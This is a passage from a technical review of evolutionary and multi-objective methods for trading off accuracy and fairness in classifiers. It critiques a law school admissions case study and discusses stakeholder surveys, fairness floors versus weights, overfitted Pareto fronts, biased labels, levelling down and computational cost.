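The experiments covered five datasets (German Credit, COMPAS, Adult income, bank marketing and law school admissions) and three kinds of model (random forests, XGBoost and neural networks). Each search tried 1,000 settings, and the researchers repeated it with ten random seeds. For comparison, they ran NSGA-II with F1 and one fairness measure at a time, also with 1,000 settings per search.

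Robertson and colleagues conclude that optimising four fairness measures together gives fronts similar to those from optimising them separately, citing a correlation of 0.991 between the hypervolumes from the two approaches. But a high correlation doesn't establish that the fronts are similar, because it would be 1 even if the five-objective search had always reached only 80% of the other's hypervolume. It also tends to be high when some datasets are much harder than others, since both methods then do badly on the same ones. If the fronts are about equally good, the five-objective search needs only 1,000 evaluations to cover what would take four separate searches 4,000.

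The second comparison was with exponentiated gradient reduction, a method that turns a limit on unfairness into a series of reweighted training problems and returns a random mixture of classifiers. The table shows how often the evolved front dominated this baseline, the baseline dominated the front, or neither dominated. Each cell covers 30 trials, ten for each kind of model.

| Data | People | F1 and parity: wins, ties, losses | F1 and equalised odds: wins, ties, losses |
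|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 764 | 30, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 30, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 20, 10, 0 | 15, 5, 10 |
| Law school | 22,342 | 10, 10, 10 | 7, 3, 20 |

The results omit the Adult income dataset because a single run of the baseline took more than 24 hours. For parity, the evolved front won most trials in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. For equalised odds, Robertson and colleagues report 7 of 12, but their table shows 8.

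The comparison favored the search because the researchers applied the baseline only to each model's most accurate settings, while the search could choose among 1,000 settings based on their fairness. The most accurate settings may leave little room to correct unfairness, and an even comparison would have tuned the baseline's settings too. Still, the baseline did better as the datasets grew, and with random forests on the law school data it won all ten trials on both measures.

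### The law school case

Robertson and colleagues chose that combination, random forests on the law school data, to demonstrate how people would use the framework. The model predicts which applicants will do well in their first year. In the example, which has two invented stakeholders, a university wants high academic standards and is wary of affirmative action that could put off applicants from well-represented groups, while its equality, diversity and inclusion committee wants a more diverse intake. They agree to start with weights of 0.5 each on F1 and the parity gap.

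They then learn that individual fairness conflicts with all three group measures and compare two models with similar error. The individually fair model accepts 8% of Black applicants, with a parity gap of 23 points, and the group-fair model accepts 13%, with a gap of 18 points, so both accept about 31% of white applicants.

In the scenario, both stakeholders fear a self-fulfilling prophecy because the group-fair model admits more unqualified Black students. The published figures make this less alarming, because most of the additional Black students are qualified according to the data. Of the five extra percentage points of Black applicants that the model accepts, three are qualified and two are not.

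The researchers also say that only 1% of Black applicants are qualified. That can't be right if an extra 3% of Black applicants are qualified but turned away by the individually fair model. The 1% is probably a share of all applicants. Since 8% of applicants are Black, about one in eight Black applicants would then be qualified, and neither model would clearly be accepting more Black students than are qualified.

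The university and the committee respond to the risk by changing the weights to 0.5 for F1, 0.2 for parity and 0.3 for individual fairness. One point of F1 was worth one point of the parity gap under the first weights and is worth 2.5 points under the new ones. F1, the university's main concern, stays at 0.5, while parity, the committee's main concern, drops from 0.5 to 0.2. This compromise is rather one-sided for a case meant to illustrate negotiation.

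The chosen model has an F1 of 0.7. Robertson and colleagues say it satisfies both parties and reduces the risk, but they break down admissions only for the two earlier models. The baseline dominated the evolved front in every trial with these data and this kind of model, so a model outside that front might have given both parties better F1 and parity.

The researchers also contradict themselves about which conflict is stronger. In the main text, they write that choosing a model for individual fairness damages group fairness less than choosing one for group fairness damages individual fairness. In the appendix, they write the opposite, with contrasts of about 0.2 for the first effect and 0.1 for the second. The appendix fits their definition of contrast. If the appendix is right, the weight that moved to individual fairness went to the measure that does more harm to the committee's own goal.

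### What people say they want

Real stakeholders might not behave like the invented ones, and surveys give mixed evidence about what they would ask for. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States to consider trade-offs in one of four uses of automated decisions. For fairness and accuracy, the options ran from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that doesn't favour brunettes but is highly incorrect, with no neutral option. Most people leaned towards accuracy (68% for hiring, 75% for mortgages, 78% for medical insurance and 80% for prison sentences). Between 37% and 45% accepted the strongest bias offered.

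Two features of the survey probably pushed people towards accuracy. Hair colour stood in for the protected attribute, and favouring brunettes lacks the history that favouring white people has. The fair option also lost a lot of accuracy for the fairness it gained. The decision trees that Valdivia and colleagues tuned narrowed the gap between groups with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

People set much stricter limits on unfairness in a study that did not ask them to give up accuracy. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people with no expertise in AI to assess a credit model. The participants chose which features to protect, which measure to use for each and how much unfairness to allow. For the most popular combinations, the average limits were between 3.2% and 6%. The four-fifths rule allows a 20% shortfall, and developers often accept 10%.

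The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that people's answers depend heavily on whether the question states what must be given up, and how much. A front shows the actual trade-off for the model and data at hand, which is a good reason to let people see one before they settle on weights.

People also disagree about what to measure. None of the participants in the study by Luo and colleagues chose demographic parity, while *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) found that demographic parity best matched people's sense of fairness. That paper also found that people cared more about accuracy when the stakes were high, for example when a prediction could change the course of a defendant's life. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI knowledge first stated their own preferences about a credit model and then negotiated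 in three groups of six. The groups usually settled their differences by combining several measures.

An evolutionary search can easily combine fairness measures by making each one another objective, but it is harder to give people the combination they want. Several participants in the credit study wanted equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness together, or counterfactual fairness and consistency. Luo and colleagues point out that "together" could mean meeting every limit, adding weighted scores or ranking the measures. Each interpretation can lead to a different choice of model from the same front.

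### A price or a floor

Weighting fairness lets better performance make up for a loss of fairness. With the final weights in the law school case, a four-point gain in F1 can offset a parity gap that is ten points wider. A fairness constraint instead sets a minimum level of fairness that a model must meet regardless of its F1.

Part of the case for weighing criteria against one another comes from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) use this view to criticise the usual fairness definitions, but acknowledge that uncertainty and the difficulty of combining different people's interests make it hard to apply. On this view, a fairness measure matters only for its effects on people, so a rule that makes everybody worse off has no value.

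Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give an example in which a minimum fairness requirement harms patients in both groups. Screening for diabetes tends to benefit patients whose risk is above 1.5%. In American survey data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above that line. If a health service has to screen the same share of each group and keeps the overall screening rate at 85%, it must screen white patients whose risk is only about 1% and skip Asian patients unless their risk is above about 2.5%. Some white patients then have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and some Asian patients miss a test they need. Equalising the share of diabetics missed in each group has much the same effect.

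The example counts against the measure as much as against the floor, because a weight on the gap in screening rates would push the service towards the same mistakes, though not as far. Chohlas-Wood's team prefers to ask about consequences directly. In one of their simulations, a city has $10,000 to pay for rides to court, and Black residents live further from the courthouse. Spending the money to maximise appearances adds 730, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides adds 710. Ordinary people can judge whether the more equal split is worth 20 more missed appearances. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) put a similar choice to a representative sample of Americans and found a broad preference for taking equity into account. Opinions varied widely within each party, but the averages for Democrats and Republicans were close.

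The case for floors is that some treatment is wrong even if it brings benefits. European law forbids insurers to charge women and men different prices, even if doing so would make them much more accurate. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) observes that technical fairness constraints do not fully capture this idea. A duty to treat people as equals may motivate these constraints, but in practice a system counts as fair under them once certain rates match, which is a judgment about outcomes. The careless lender that Hardt and colleagues described would pass a parity floor, and few people who believe in a duty of equal treatment would accept that.

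The survey by Bosri and colleagues gives a more practical reason for floors. Some participants accepted bias because the affected group was small and everyone else would still get correct results. If a majority sets the weights, it can decide that a minority's fair treatment matters little, and protecting people from such decisions is one of the main purposes of anti-discrimination law.

The impossibility results rule out exact equality on every measure when base rates differ, so anyone setting several floors has to choose a few measures and allow some tolerance. This takes the same judgment about what matters most as setting weights does.

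### Who may set them

Legislatures and regulators have the best claim to set minimum fairness standards. They answer to the public, and a standard that binds every company removes the advantage of being the least fair. But a general rule fits particular cases badly, and it lasts only as long as its political support, as was shown when American agencies withdrew the four-fifths rule.

Companies usually set the weights, since they build the model and know what errors cost, but they also gain from a low weight on fairness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends that moral discussion end with stakeholders choosing between points on the Pareto front. In its lending example, the bank would lose money at most points on the front, and the suggested compromises are all profitable. This is sensible because a bank that loses money on every loan will stop lending. But it also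 sets a minimum for the bank, at zero profit, while leaving everyone else's interests open to negotiation, so applicants could reasonably ask for a minimum as well.

People subject to the decisions have the most at stake, and they notice things that experts leave out. Participants in the study by Luo and colleagues wanted protection against unfairness based on whether a person has a telephone or how many dependents they support. People affected by the decisions can also set limits without learning any fairness measures. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), stakeholders look at pairs of people and say whether one should be treated at least as well as the other. Each judgment becomes a constraint, and the program looks for the most accurate mixture of classifiers that satisfies these constraints, with some allowance for violations.

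It is hard to decide which of those people to ask and what to do when they disagree. Combining feedback from 66 people made a loan model less equal by age. Card and Smith stress the question of who counts, and people whose applications will be rejected in the future are unlikely to be consulted now. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes a decision-maker or social planner who selects from the front according to stakeholders' priorities, but that one person must still interpret what many others want.

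For decisions that the law already covers, such as hiring and insurance, it seems best for someone outside the company to set a floor on one or two measures before anybody sees the front. If the company sets the floor afterwards, it can place it just below the scores of the model it already prefers. Once the floor is set, the people affected can look at the actual trade-offs among the remaining models and help set the weights for choosing between them. An evolutionary search suits this because people can usually change the floor or the weights without a new search. If no model on the front meets the floor, the developer has to search again near the floor, change the kind of model, or conclude that the decision should not be automated with those data.

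## How far the measured trade-offs can be trusted

A search compares only the models it has tried, so it cannot rule out an equally fair model that loses less accuracy. A committee that rejects a fairer model for losing five points of accuracy is assuming that no such model exists. The measured loss also depends on who is in the test data, whether their recorded outcomes are right, and what the fairness measure counts as an improvement.

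### The best possible front

For yes-or-no decisions with one fairness score, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that every rule on the true front uses a separate cut-off for each group. The cut-off applies to each person's probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan.

To see why for demographic parity, suppose a lender accepts an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and rejects another from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping the two raises the expected number of repaid loans by 0.1 and leaves the parity gap unchanged, because the group's acceptance rate stays the same. The lender can keep swapping until everyone accepted from the group has a higher chance of repaying than everyone rejected, which is the same as setting a cut-off for that group.

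With two groups, a developer can therefore approximate the true front by trying 100 cut-offs for each group and keeping the non-dominated pairs among the 10,000. Wilms and Heitz did this on Adult income with a logistic regression, and their front dominated the one from a gradient method designed to find whole fronts. They picked the best pairs on the test data, which makes their result look slightly better than it should, although the test set was large (40,222 people). Their rules also used the protected attribute, which the gradient method did not. That does not explain the whole difference, because their front was ahead even at its most accurate point, where one cut-off is best for everybody.

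The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a developer has only a model's estimates, and a better model would move the front. The theorem also covers only one fairness score, so it does not apply to equalised odds or to most of the searches with several fairness measures.

The best evidence on equalised odds comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, in which Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods with 50 random settings for each. For each task, they took the most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs for each group to allow gaps of different sizes between groups. The adjusted versions matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

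Earlier comparisons often favoured newer fairness methods because they used models that started from different levels of accuracy, and because they held the model with adjusted cut-offs to a stricter fairness limit than the model it was compared with. Cruz and Hardt removed both differences with a step they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and finds the cut-off for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are, and the developer can then adjust every model's cut-offs to meet the same fairness limit.

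Cruz and Hardt did not test an evolutionary method, but their result matters for searches over settings. An evolutionary search may find better settings than 50 random tries, but it would then also produce a more accurate model whose cut-offs could be adjusted. To show that evolving for fairness adds something, a study should compare its trade-off front with the one from adjusting the cut-offs of its own most accurate model.

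Training for fairness may still help in other ways. On three of the five main datasets, the model with the most accurate scores was produced using a fairness method. Separate cut-offs for each group are often illegal. In American hiring, for example, a different pass mark for each race would be disparate treatment. Separate cut-offs also damage individual fairness, since two people with the same score can get different decisions. Leaving out the protected attribute does not necessarily prevent unequal treatment of groups. In Wilms and Heitz's comparison, the gradient method had no access to the attribute but still learned to treat the groups as though they had different cut-offs, presumably through correlated features.

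Meeting several fairness limits at once reduces accuracy far more than meeting one. Jiang and Dobriban (2025, *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*) adjusted a neural network's predictions to keep four gaps near 5 percentage points: the parity gap and the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. They compared the result with an "oracle", the best possible adjustment of the same scores, found using the test labels. ACSIncome, a modern successor to the Adult income data, has 1.6 million records.

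| Accuracy | COMPAS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 68% | 79% |
| Limit on the parity gap only | 67% | 78% |
| Four limits | 61% | 69% |
| Four limits, oracle | 62% | 69% |

The method is therefore not to blame for the loss of seven to ten points, at least for these scores, though a better network might lose less. On ACSIncome, the limits also raised the gap in false omission rates, which had no limit, from 8 points to 23. When Jiang and Dobriban limited that gap too, along with the gaps in true positive rates and positive predictive value, accuracy fell to 57% even with looser limits of 10 points. The gap in false positive rates, which no longer had a limit, grew from 9 points to 57. A front can therefore understate the loss of accuracy by leaving out a fairness measure that would increase it.

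Hypervolume increases with a front's width as well as its closeness to the best front, so it does not measure closeness alone. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, therefore propose measuring closeness, spread and number of solutions separately. They note that fairness researchers have rarely used such indicators.

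### Fronts that shrink on new people

Even if a search finds good models, its front usually looks better on the data that guided the search than on anyone else. Suppose a developer checks candidates on 100 people from each of two groups, and every candidate would in the long run accept 50% of one group and 40% of the other. The true gap is always 10 points. With so few people, the measured gap has a standard error of

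$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} = 0.07$$

or 7 points. About 4% of the candidates will then seem to have a gap below 1 point. If the developer tests 100 candidates and their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one will look almost perfectly fair. The errors are not really independent, because all the candidates face the same people, but a search may also try 15,000 candidates instead of 100.

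When an employer chooses test weights to produce a diverse group of recruits, the group may be less diverse than predicted once the weights are applied to new applicants. Psychologists who study hiring call this diversity shrinkage. In *Diversity shrinkage*, Song, Wee and Newman (2017) measured it in simulations that varied the sample size and the kinds of test. Shrinkage was sizeable for a mix of cognitive tests and other measures, such as personality, when the sample had 500 people or fewer. It was usually negligible for a set of specific cognitive tests when the sample had at least 100 people. Shrinkage was also larger when the predicted improvement in diversity was large, so employers should be most careful with those predictions.

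Two of Geden and Andrews' three hiring datasets are small enough that shrinkage can be large, since the searches used only about 264 managers and 291 bankers. The published results are for people outside the search, so they already include some shrinkage, but it was probably largest for the formulas that had looked fairest during the search.

In Song and colleagues' simulations, despite shrinkage, the Pareto weights typically still beat equal weights on new people when the sample had at least 100 people. Equal weights are not fitted to a sample, so their results do not shrink in this way, but those results are worse to begin with.

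De Corte, Sackett and Lievens (2019), in *Robustness, sensitivity and sampling variability of Pareto-optimal selection system solutions*, found the same under tougher conditions. Their simulation varied ten factors, including the size and make-up of the applicant pool and the distribution of scores, across 3,888 combinations. Pareto-optimal systems gave a better balance of quality and diversity more often than other systems, even when conditions differed from those used to calculate the weights. The same researchers, who had proposed the method, later reported a less favorable result in *A comprehensive examination of the cross-validity of Pareto-Optimal versus fixed-weight...* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2022). Pareto systems did better on average with 100 or more applicants, but some fixed-weight systems could match them even with 500.

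These studies had two goals, quality and diversity. An evolutionary search with six or eight objectives is more likely to produce results that look good by luck, so it may need data on more people.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a final test set that is not used to run the search or choose a model. Saini and colleagues, who evolved sample weights, built the front on the test data, which removes this safeguard. For hiring, Song (2018), in *Diversity shrinkage of pareto-optimal solutions in hiring practice*, derived formulas that estimate the shrinkage in advance and developed a method that discourages extreme weights. Tang (2023), in *Diversity tradeoff curves in personnel selection*, notes that most studies of shrinkage calculate weights from a single employer's data, and compares this with pooling evidence from many studies.

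### Accuracy measured against doubtful records

A front shows accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are unfair, a model can lose measured accuracy by being right.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in each group are good workers. Past managers recognised all 50 in group 1, but only 30 of the 50 in group 2. One model copies the managers' verdicts, while another identifies all the good workers.

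| | Copies the records | Identifies the good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the records | 100% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Parity gap | 20 points | 0 |
| Equalised-odds gap against the records | 0 | 29 points |

On a front of accuracy and parity, closing the gap would appear to lower accuracy by 10 points, when it actually raises it by 10. Equalised odds is even more misleading. Of the 70 workers in group 2 recorded as bad, the better model accepts 20 who are actually good, so its false positive rate appears to be 29% in group 2 and zero in group 1. A search for accuracy and equalised odds would discard this model, since the model that copies the records scores perfectly on both. Parity avoids this problem because it does not use the records.

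The opposite mistake is also possible. If group 2 really has only 30 good workers, the loss of accuracy is real, and the second model is accepting 20 people who will do badly. The records look the same in both cases, so searching them cannot show which is true. That requires other evidence, such as new ratings of a sample of workers by independent assessors who don't know which group each worker belongs to.

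Loan records are more trustworthy than managers' ratings, but they cover only applicants the bank accepted. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

Training for fairness does not always lower measured accuracy. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, some models trained with fairness methods were more accurate on test data than ordinary models of the same type. They suggest the fairness methods may have benefited from using far more computing. They also cite research in which fairness methods improved learning from noisy labels by focusing more on small groups.

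### The same few datasets

Evolutionary fairness studies often use the Adult income, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Using the same datasets makes algorithms easier to compare, but Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and German Credit because of their faults.

The COMPAS dataset has measurement biases and label leakage (information about the outcome gets into the inputs). Its records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, the records will overstate that group's reoffending, and every Pareto front based on them will contain the same error.

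The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover each applicant's sex accurately. The errors undermine any study that used the dataset to compare men and women, including Irfan and colleagues' work on evolved causal graphs.

Adult income is larger, with about 49,000 records, but its task is artificial. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and nobody uses such a prediction to set a person's current salary. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and moving it changes the share of each group that earns more than the cut-off. The accuracy a model loses by meeting parity depends directly on the difference between those shares.

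Cruz and Hardt used five newer sets of American census data with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. At that size, chance affects the results much less. If a test set has two groups of 160,000 people each, the standard error of the gap in their acceptance rates is less than 0.2 points, compared with 7 points in the example with 100 people per group.

The measured gap also depends on which groups a study includes. When Cruz and Hardt used the four largest racial groups in the newer ACSIncome data, the most accurate model had an equalised-odds gap of 38 points. With only white and black people, the gap was 16 points. Many evolutionary studies reduce race to two categories, such as white and non-white, and may therefore report a smaller gap than a lender or employer would face.

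These faults do less harm to comparisons of two algorithms than to estimates of how much fairness reduces performance. If one search finds a better front than another on German Credit, it may well be the better search. But a bank today cannot use a front from those data to estimate how much profit it would lose by treating women and men equally.

### Closing a gap by levelling down

A fairness gap measures the difference between two groups, so a model can close it by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, if a model is better at recognising qualified people in group 1 than in group 2, a developer can close the gap by making it recognise more qualified people in group 2 or fewer in group 1.

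| Model | Qualified accepted in groups 1 and 2 | Unqualified accepted in groups 1 and 2 | Accuracy | Gap among the qualified (points) | Gap among the unqualified (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 and 30 | 5 and 5 | 82.5% | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Levelled down | 30 and 30 | 5 and 5 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Levelled up | 45 and 45 | 5 and 35 | 75% | 0 | 60 | 30 |

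Levelling down rejects another 15 qualified people in group 1 and helps nobody in group 2. Levelling up accepts another 15 qualified people in group 2, but also another 30 unqualified ones, because the model does not separate qualified from unqualified people well enough. The levelled-down model is at least as good on every measure in the table, so it Pareto-dominates the levelled-up one. A search that used these objectives would therefore keep the levelled-down model and discard the other.

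Some methods level down by drawing lots. Jiang and Dobriban's does this when no cut-off gives a group the required error rates. In the example, group 1 has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and needs rates of 60% and 10%. The program can get there by ignoring the model for 37.5% of the group, chosen at random, and giving those people a one-in-ten chance of acceptance instead:

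$$0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 0.6$$

The false positive rate stays at 10%. Jiang and Dobriban report that their method intervened in only about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. These figures cannot include every changed decision, because changing 3% of decisions can lower accuracy by at most three points, not ten. They seem to include only the changes made after the program has moved each group's cut-off.

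Requiring strict equality makes levelling down more likely, as equalised odds did in Hardt and colleagues' lending study. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for random decisions.

A fairness score based on benefits rather than acceptance rates can favour rules that withhold treatment from the people who need it most. Wilms and Heitz simulated a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not, and looked for rules that give two groups the same average benefit. On most of the front, the best rule treated people in group 1 only if their probability of having the disease was *below* a cut-off, which closed the gap by lowering that group's average benefit.

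A developer can avoid rewarding levelling down by having the search maximise the result for the worse-off group instead of minimising the gap. Wilms and Heitz's theorem also allows this objective, and an evolutionary search needs no other change to use it. In the table, the original and levelled-down models both accept 60% of qualified people in the worse-off group, and the levelled-up model accepts 90%. With accuracy as the other objective, the original model dominates the levelled-down one, and the levelled-up one joins the front.

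Levelling down matters less when places are limited. If a company will hire exactly 80 people, every place taken from one group goes to someone else. Levelling down matters most when there is no limit, as in a hospital that could treat everyone who is ill.

### Cost compared with other methods

Adjusting cut-offs takes by far the least computation of any way to trace a front, since the developer trains one model and does the rest by arithmetic. Methods that build fairness into training take more computation, but usually much less than training thousands of candidates.

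One of the strongest competing methods is exponentiated gradient reduction, which beat evolved random forests on Robertson and colleagues' law school data. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended it to handle several fairness limits at once and decisions with more than two outcomes. After each round of training, the method raises the penalty on the limits the classifiers violate most, which changes the data weights for the next round. Across ten datasets and six baselines, it improved fairness by up to 92%, and they conclude that it did so without making predictions worse.

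Each run gives one model for one set of limits, so the cost of tracing a front grows quickly with the number of measures. Cruz and Hardt found that the original version took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model with gradient-boosted trees. Suppose the same holds for several limits and a developer wants to try five levels of each:

| Fairness measures | Runs | Equivalent ordinary training runs |
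|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 250 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 625 | 6,250 |

Robertson and colleagues' search over four fairness measures trained 1,000 candidates. By these rough figures, reduction takes less computation for one or two measures, and evolution takes less for three or more. A developer who already knows which limits matter needs only one run, however many measures there are.

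Evolution becomes impractical for large neural networks. Gradient training calculates a useful change to every weight at once, whereas an evolutionary search has to try changes and measure the results. With millions of weights, few random changes are improvements. A population of 100 networks with a billion weights each would also need 400 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per weight. Evolving only the training settings avoids storing a population of networks but still requires a full training run for every candidate.

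Gradient methods can find fronts for such networks if the fairness measures are smooth. Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, replaced yes-or-no decisions with a smooth curve so that they could calculate gradients for groups defined by combinations of traits, such as Black women. Their method switches between three ways of searching for a change that improves prediction and fairness together, one of which makes exploratory changes when progress stalls. On four datasets, it reduced unfairness while keeping accuracy competitive. Mondal and colleagues describe the method as proven to reach Pareto-optimal models, but they guarantee only Pareto stationarity, which means that no small change would improve every objective at once, though a quite different network could still be better on all of them.

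Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest combining fair training with adjusted cut-offs. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested such a combination on two tabular datasets, training a model until its gap dropped below a set level and then adjusting its predictions. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

Evolutionary search could still be useful with a large network if it kept the weights fixed and searched only for the cut-offs. Candidates would then need no training, and the search could use any fairness measure. Mondal and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Nagpal and others that uses NSGA-II and a particle swarm with a "reject option", which handles decisions near the cut-off separately. But adjusting a network's decisions does not remove bias from what the network has learned. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular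 data, so their result does not show that good cut-offs are enough for image or text models.
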